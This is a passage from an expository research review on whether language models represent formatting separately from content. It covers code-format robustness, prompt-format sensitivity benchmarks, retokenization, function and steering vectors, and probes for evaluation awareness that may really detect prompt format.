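The researchers also subtracted each original program's vector in a middle layer from the vector for its rewritten version, then plotted the differences in two dimensions. The differences from spacing rewrites and naming rewrites formed clearly separate groups, as did those from individual spacing rules. If every spacing rewrite moved the vectors in a common direction, that direction would be a candidate for a formatting feature.

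The map doesn't establish this. A rule that adds a space before a semicolon always ends in the same token, so its differences would form a group even if the model represented nothing beyond that token. A stronger test would be to compute a spacing direction from some of the rules and check whether it also appears in the others.

### Blank lines, split lines and tabs

Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, tested six models on Java, C++ and JavaScript. Each prompt described a function and contained about the first half of its code, and the model had to write the rest. The researchers changed the format in six ways:

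- They turned the description from a block comment into single-line comments.
- They added a blank line after the description.
- They added a blank line after the code.
- They added a line break at a random place between two lines.
- They split the longest line of code in two.
- They replaced some indents of spaces with tabs, or tabs with four spaces.

Each kind of change produced five versions of a prompt. One score counts a problem as solved only if all five versions lead to working code, and a more lenient one requires three. These are the results for the two strongest models, with all six kinds of change combined.

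| Model | Language | Original prompt | At least three of five versions | All five versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magicoder 7B | Java | 86% | 83% | 79% |
| Magicoder 7B | C++ | 61% | 62% | 51% |
| Magicoder 7B | JavaScript | 74% | 73% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Java | 77% | 81% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | C++ | 63% | 63% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | JavaScript | 68% | 68% | 55% |

The stricter score exaggerates the effect of formatting. A model with an independent 95% chance of success on each version would succeed on all five only 77% of the time, even if the format made no difference, while success on the original prompt required only one correct answer. By the lenient score, the format changes barely lowered these two models' results. Some older models' results fell more. InCoder 1B solved 32% of the original Java problems, but only 26% by the lenient score and 15% by the strict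 one.

Comparing the format changes with another set of edits avoids this problem, because both sets used five versions. In the other set, Rabbi and colleagues changed symbols without changing what the code does, for example by renaming a variable, swapping the two sides of a comparison or adding code that never runs. By the strict score, models were more robust to the format changes than to the symbol changes in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language.

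Only one of the six format changes concerns indentation, and the combined scores do not show its effect separately. Swapping tabs and spaces is still a useful way to study indentation features, because one tab and four spaces can mark the same depth with different tokens. A feature for indent depth should respond equally to both, while a feature for runs of spaces should respond only to the spaces.

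In *Compressed Code*, Siniaev, Chelombitko and Komissarov (2026) measured which tokens seven models were most likely to produce with no prompt. Spaces were more probable than tabs in every model. This preference probably reflects how often each occurs in the training data, and it doesn't show whether the models understand that both can mark the same block.

### A detector that works without layout

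Layout can also reveal who wrote a program. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, built a detector for AI-written code from two versions of a small code model, one trained further on AI-written files and the other on human-written files. For each token $x_t$, they compared the probabilities that the two versions assigned to it:

$$s_t = \log p_{\text{AI}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{human}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

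The file's score is the average of $s_t$ over its tokens, and a high score suggests that an AI wrote the file.

To check whether the detector depended mainly on layout, the researchers trained a simple classifier on nine whitespace measurements. They also removed all indents and blank lines from the test files and reduced each run of spaces within a line to one, keeping the line breaks between lines of code, and then ran the unchanged detector again. The results are reported as AUROC, the probability that a random file with AI-written code scores higher than a random human-written file. Guessing gives 0.5.

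| Files compared with human-written ones | Whitespace alone | Detector, original files | Detector, formatting erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written from a specification | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.925 |
| The same, by AI models not used in training | 0.643 | 0.968 | 0.941 |
| AI rewrite of a whole human file | 0.666 | 0.972 | 0.914 |
| Human beginning, AI ending | 0.539 | 0.711 | 0.675 |
| Human file that an AI reorganised in place | 0.600 | 0.810 | 0.741 |
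| Human file with AI-written sections inside | 0.504 | 0.601 | 0.619 |

Whitespace alone distinguishes fully AI-written files from human ones only slightly better than chance. The detector does much better than that even with nearly all the formatting removed, so it must rely mostly on the symbols. Whitespace helps least when an AI fills gaps in a human file, probably because the AI copies the surrounding layout.

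These results concern a detector, not code models in general. A detector can use names and comments to recognise a program's author without identifying the program's structure, such as which block a line belongs to. In a separate test on nearly the same files, the detector reached an average AUROC of 0.787 from comments alone. The formatting test removed the indents from Python files, which destroys their block structure, but Xu and colleagues measured only whether the detector could still recognise AI-written code.

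### What a probe for nesting depth would have to show

All these experiments change the text or measure the output. Li and colleagues also compare vectors but do not intervene on them. None of the experiments changes a model's representation of indentation while leaving its representation of syntax alone, so none separates the two causally.

A probe can be trained to predict nesting depth, the number of blocks around a token. Good accuracy on ordinary code doesn't show whether the model represents the blocks or only the width of the indent, because the two usually match. In tidy code with four spaces per level, a line at depth $d$ has an indent of $4d$ spaces, so a probe trained to predict one also predicts the other.

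The two require different calculations. In Java, apart from braces in comments and quoted text, a model could find the depth at token $i$ by counting:

$$d_i = (\text{opening braces before } i) - (\text{closing braces before } i)$$

Before `total += 1;` in the Java example, two braces have opened, one for the loop and one for the list of prices, and two have closed, so the depth is zero despite the indent. Counting braces requires information from the whole program so far. In Python, the model can get the depth from the current line's indent, as long as it also knows how many spaces the program uses per level.

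An experimenter could use randomly indented Java to test whether a model represents syntax separately from indentation. They could train one probe to predict the nesting depth set by the braces and another to predict the width of the indent. If both probes work on the same tokens, the model represents the two separately enough for a probe to read each one. The experimenter could also test the depth probe on Java written on a single line, which has no indents.

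### An experiment that would separate the two

To show which representation a model uses, an experimenter needs a prediction that depends on the block but not on the layout. The keyword `break`, which ends a loop early, would work in both Java and Python. Suppose the program text ends just after `if (total > 4)` in Java or `if total > 4:` in Python. `break` is a sensible next word if that line is inside a loop and an error otherwise.

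In Java, the experimenter can make the indent and the braces disagree:

| Position according to the braces | Position suggested by the indent | Probability of `break` if the model uses braces | Probability of `break` if the model uses indents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the loop | Inside | High | High |
| Inside the loop | Outside | High | Low |
| Outside the loop | Inside | Low | High |
| Outside the loop | Outside | Low | Low |

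The indents should also have the same number of tokens. Indents of four and eight spaces would in GPT-4's tokenizer, but a line with no indent would have no indent tokens, so the loop should be inside another block. Misindenting other lines at random would make the conflicting lines less conspicuous, but it would also make the whole program look less like the training data.

This test would show which cue affects the output. A causal test inside the model would change only the component along the indent probe's direction, measure the probability of `break` and the predicted indent of the next line, then repeat this with the depth probe's direction. If the model separates layout from structure in Java, changing the indent component should affect the next indent but not `break`.

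Changing the depth component should affect `break`. It may also affect the next indent, because programmers normally indent according to depth, so an effect on both would not count against separation. Random changes of the same size would show whether the edits simply disrupt the model. The experimenter should also check whether symbols affect the indent component, since code symbols such as `}}` can disturb Claude 3.5 Haiku's count of characters in a line.

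Python needs a different comparison because the indent is part of its syntax. However, Python ignores indents inside an open bracket, so the uneven layout of this list has no effect:

```python
prices = [
    3,
        2,
]
```

Moving `2,` changes only the layout, while moving a line into or out of a loop changes both the layout and the program. If a model represents indentation and nesting depth separately, its representation of indentation should change in both cases, but its representation of depth should change only in the second.

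The experimenter could then change the indent component of a line in a loop, one layer at a time. Suppose this affects the probability of `break` when done in early layers but not in later ones, while changing depth in those later layers still does. Then the model has probably converted the indent into block structure somewhere in between.

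## Why does reformatting a prompt change a model's answers?

Suppose a prompt gives a model two examples of a task and then a new case:

```
hot -> cold
big -> small
clean ->
```

The prompt has the same words and symbols when it is written on one line, as `hot -> cold big -> small clean ->`. Changes this small can move a model's accuracy by tens of percentage points. This is the main behavioural objection to a clean separation, because a model that kept formatting apart from content might be expected to answer "dirty" either way.

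A model could represent formatting and meaning along independent directions and still use both to choose its words. In a list of word pairs, for example, line breaks show where each pair ends. If the pairs are all on one line, "cold" from one pair and "big" from the next could be read as a phrase. Whether sensitivity to formatting is evidence against separate representations therefore depends on what causes it.

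### How large is the effect?

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) published the best-known measurements in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a grammar that turns a format such as `Passage: <text> || Answer: <text>` into equivalent ones by changing the separators, the spacing, the capitalisation of the labels or the numbering of the options. For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten formats at random and calculated the spread, the difference in accuracy between the best format and the worst. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5 had spreads of up to 56 points. A format that worked well for one model often did not work well for another.

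Many of these edits change symbols or capital letters as well as whitespace. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character between the examples in a prompt. They tried a line break and 29 symbols on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions.

| Model | MMLU, best separator | MMLU, worst separator | Spread on MMLU | Spread on ARC |
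|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (`&`) | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.2% (`!`) | 64.2% (`)`) | 16.1 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.0% (`!`) | 41.5% (`#`) | 23.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2% (`!`) | 30.8% (`?`) | 29.4 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (`@`) | 33.0% (`?`) | 45.6 | Not given |

A spread depends on the single worst format, so it can exaggerate the usual effect of reformatting. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% across all the separators, with a standard deviation of 8.8. Its score with the question mark was more than four standard deviations below that average. A low score can also mean that the model answered in an unexpected form. Sclar and colleagues found larger spreads when they scored the text a model wrote than when they checked which valid option the model gave the highest probability.

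The clearest case of formatting in the strict sense is a test in which Llama 3.1 8B sorted bank customers' questions into categories with arbitrary names such as `class_00`. Its accuracy varied between 20% and 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples.

### Has the effect shrunk?

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested newer models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with no examples in the prompt. One group of edits, which they call padding, adds characters such as spaces, line breaks and quotation marks at the beginning and end of the prompt. Another group, at the word level, introduces typos, split or merged words, and extra spaces. For each benchmark and each group, they took the edit that lowered the score most, then averaged these drops over the six benchmarks.

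| Model | Loss from padding (points) | Loss from word-level edits (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.8 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 16.5 | 8.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 7.2 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 9.4 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that frontier models are about as sensitive as smaller open ones. That is true of the word-level edits, but padding a prompt with whitespace and stray symbols at its edges is closer to pure formatting, and it hardly affected the two commercial models. So sensitivity to formatting seems to have shrunk in the strongest models, at least for padding. The evidence is indirect, since nobody has run the separator test and the padding test on the same generations of models. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, and both companies have since released stronger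 models.

*CombEval* (2026) tested the related effect of wording by giving models counting problems in two equivalent phrasings. The share of problems that GPT-5.5, one of those later models, solved in both phrasings was only 0.76% below its score on the original phrasing. The gap was larger for weaker models.

Increasing a model's size reduces prompt sensitivity less reliably. According to *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), sensitivity falls with model size within a series, with instruction tuning, and with the first example added to a prompt. Su and colleagues' results for Llama on ARC fit this, but on a test of common-sense questions the spread rose from 29 points for the 8B model to 40 for the 70B model.

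### Does reformatting work by changing the tokens?

Putting the example on one line changes the separator and, in GPT-4's tokenization, also turns `big` into `␣big`, so the model receives a different token for the same word.

*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) studies token boundaries alone by splitting the same text into different tokens from the model's own vocabulary. For example, "probable" can be one token, or `prob` followed by `able`. In GPT-4's vocabulary, three spaces in a row can be one, two or three tokens. The text stays identical byte for byte, so any change in the answer must come from the tokenization.

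The researchers gave OLMo-2 7B programming problems at several stages of its training. In each layer $\ell$ they compared the last token's vector under an alternative tokenization $\mu$ with its vector under the standard one:

$$x_\ell^{\mu} = h_\ell^{\mu} - h_\ell^{0}$$

As training went on, the average difference shrank in every layer they plotted except the last, where it grew. They conclude that the model learned to treat different tokenizations partly alike, although its training text used only the standard one. In their numbering, only a normalisation step separates the last layer from the one before, so the growth there reflects rescaling and not a new computation. Differences caused by typos followed the same pattern, so the shrinkage may not be specific to tokenization.

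The remaining differences affect behaviour. At every stage, OLMo-2 failed more often on retokenized problems than on the standard versions, though it also solved a few problems only when they were retokenized. It did worse on retokenized problems than on problems with typos.

These results show that token boundaries alone can change an answer, but not how much of the sensitivity to formatting comes from those boundaries. Retokenization usually lengthens the whole prompt, while a new separator affects only the tokens beside it. When Li and colleagues tested models on program code, added spaces kept most of their effect even when the tokenizer split the names in the same way, which suggests that changed tokens are only part of the cause.

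### Does formatting tell the model what it is reading?

Formatting could also change an answer because it is evidence about the document. In a similar case, the string `@@` disturbed Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count.

Su and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a lookup task, where the prompt lists keys with their values and the model must return the value for one key. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. They also used an ablation-based score to measure attention to each key, and the correct key scored 25% higher with a line break than with a space. This fits the idea that line breaks help the model identify where each entry begins and ends. However, the score does not show whether better attention caused the better answers or something else caused both.

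Adding a sentence that named the separator also raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on the common-sense questions, from 29.9% to 57.8%. Changed tokens cannot easily explain this, because the examples had the same tokens with and without the sentence. But the sentence also described the examples as multiple-choice questions with answers. A control that removed only the mention of the separator would show which piece of information helped.

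Some common separators did badly, so unfamiliarity does not fully explain the effect. The worst one for Qwen2.5 was `#`, which starts a heading in markdown and a comment in Python. The model may have treated the next example as a heading, but nobody has tested this.

Sclar and colleagues also found that accuracy tended to vary more across formats when the formats were easier to tell apart using the model's internal vectors. This correlation would hold if the model used the format to recognise the kind of text, but also if its representation of the task included the format.

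### Does the representation of a task include its format?

When a prompt contains examples of a task, a few attention heads carry much of the information about what the task is. The sum of their outputs is called a function vector. If function vectors represented only the task, they would stay the same when the format changed.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this in two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models. To find the heads, they broke the pattern in a prompt, for instance by replacing `hot -> cold` with `house -> cold`. They then patched in a head's average output $\bar{a}$ from intact prompts and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

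$$\text{effect} = P(y \mid \text{broken prompt}, a := \bar{a}) - P(y \mid \text{broken prompt})$$

The function vectors came from the attention heads with the largest average effects. The tasks covered seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals. Each relation appeared as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English.

Function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts for the same relation were nearly at right angles. Vectors from the same type of question were similar even across relations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) had found the same pattern, with multiple-choice vectors forming one cluster regardless of the relation.

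The researchers also picked out a second set of heads, whose outputs were similar for the same relation in every format. They call the sum of these outputs a concept vector. To compare the two kinds of vector, they added each to a prompt that mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with "salty". Without a vector, Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to the first token of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which token's probability each antonym vector raised most, in percentage points.

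| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | `␣sweet` (+56) | `␣sweet` (+49) |
| French, open-ended | `␣su` (+31) | `␣sweet` (+54) |
| English, multiple choice | `␣(` (+53) | `␣sweet` (+35) |

The `␣su` is probably the start of "sucré", French for "sweet", and answers in the multiple-choice prompts began with the bracket. The function vector therefore carried the format of its source prompts into a prompt where it made no sense.

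The concept vectors show that these models also have a representation of the relation that is largely independent of format, but it seems to affect their answers less. Concept vectors generally had smaller effects, and almost none in prompts without examples. In Llama 3.1 70B, the top 20 heads for the two kinds of vector had none in common. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split, with models using different, partly overlapping components depending on whether examples or written instructions set the same task.

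This is the best evidence that the representation a model acts on mixes format with content. But multiple choice changes much more than the layout. The correct output is a letter instead of a word, so a vector that produces the answer has to differ between the two formats. A stricter test would extract function vectors from the same antonym pairs, separated once by line breaks and once by spaces. If accuracy fell while the vectors hardly changed, something other than the vectors would have to be the cause.

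### Can researchers change the format of an answer alone?

Steering experiments offer evidence for the opposite view. In these experiments, researchers add a direction, called a steering vector, to the residual stream while the model writes. If a steering vector can turn an answer into a bulleted list without changing the information in it, format and content must be at least partly separable.

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, built such vectors for Phi-3, Mistral 7B and two Gemma 2 models. They ran each request with and without an instruction, such as one asking for valid JSON, a structured data format. The average difference between the two vectors at the last token, scaled to length 1, gave a direction $u$. While the model answered a new request, they added $c\,u$ to every token's vector $x$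 in one layer, where

$$c = \bar{z} - x \cdot u$$

and $\bar{z}$ is the average component along $u$ in prompts that contain the instruction. The new component is then exactly $\bar{z}$, because $(x + c\,u) \cdot u = x \cdot u + c = \bar{z}$. Everything at right angles to $u$ stays the same in that layer.

Without any written instruction, the models met the format requirement about 10% of the time by chance and about 30% of the time with steering. With a written instruction alone, they met it 60% to 90% of the time. Only some of the requirements concerned layout, since they also included lower case, quotation marks and the language of the answer. The steering vector for JSON promoted the word "json" as well as an opening brace, so the vectors were not purely about layout either.

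To measure how much the content of the answers suffered, the researchers had GPT-4o write five yes-or-no questions about what a good answer to each request should contain, then use them to score the models' answers. Steering lowered the score about as much as adding the written instruction did. In a few cases, steering produced repetition or nonsense. The score measures content only roughly, because two answers could both satisfy the questions and still give different facts.

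Some formats are easier to steer than others. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) ranks bullet points and capitals for emphasis among the ten most effective traits in both models it covers, and rhyme and screenplay form among the ten least effective. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, so adding the same vector at every token is poorly suited to it.

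Steering content can also damage format. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), the model had to copy a document into one field of a JSON object and write two other fields, each with a different target behaviour. No fixed steering strength produced both behaviours reliably, and strengths large enough to work could break the JSON. Adjusting the strength of the same vectors to the context produced both behaviours and kept the JSON intact. The damage therefore came largely from how strongly the vectors acted at each point, not from an unavoidable overlap between the directions for format and content.

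### When a probe for a concept reads the format

If format has such a strong effect inside a model, a probe trained to detect a concept may instead detect the format that usually comes with it. This happened with probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers had trained probes to separate benchmark questions from users' requests and taken the probes' high accuracy as evidence of this ability. But benchmark questions also differ in format, often using a fixed template and lettered options.

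*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) exposed the problem by varying format and purpose independently. Devbunova had a language model rewrite ordinary requests as benchmark questions, and used the first lines of dialogues from a comprehension test as free-form evaluation prompts. She trained two probes for Llama 3.1 8B, one on only standard benchmark questions and ordinary requests, and the other on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows how many prompts each probe classified as evaluation.

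| Prompts | Format | Intended label | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Benchmark | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Lines from test dialogues | Free | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests | Free | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests, rewritten | Benchmark | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe's classifications matched the prompt format almost perfectly. Prompt length was not the reason, because Devbunova had matched it in the training data. Formal language was not the reason either, because requests rewritten in an academic tone without the template were almost never classified as evaluation. The template also added text, including answer options, so the probe may have responded to that text rather than to the arrangement of the lines.

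The second probe scored 100% on the first lines of test dialogues, which look like ordinary conversation and contain little that could reveal a test. This suggests that the probe learned to recognise the dataset, so its success does not show that the model represents evaluation as such. Devbunova describes these prompts as an approximation and does not claim that evaluation awareness is absent.

Removing format information statistically is a weaker control. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B that distinguished three types of reasoning with 100% accuracy. Each type was represented by a single benchmark. They then subtracted from the model's internal vectors everything that the benchmark's identity, the number of answer options and the response length could predict. Accuracy fell to 33.5%, about chance, and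 they attribute the probe's entire success to format.

That conclusion goes too far, because each type of reasoning came from only one benchmark. Subtracting everything that identifies the benchmark also subtracts everything that identifies the type of reasoning, so accuracy would have collapsed whether the probe had detected the benchmark or the type of reasoning. To tell them apart, the researchers would need questions of each reasoning type in each format.
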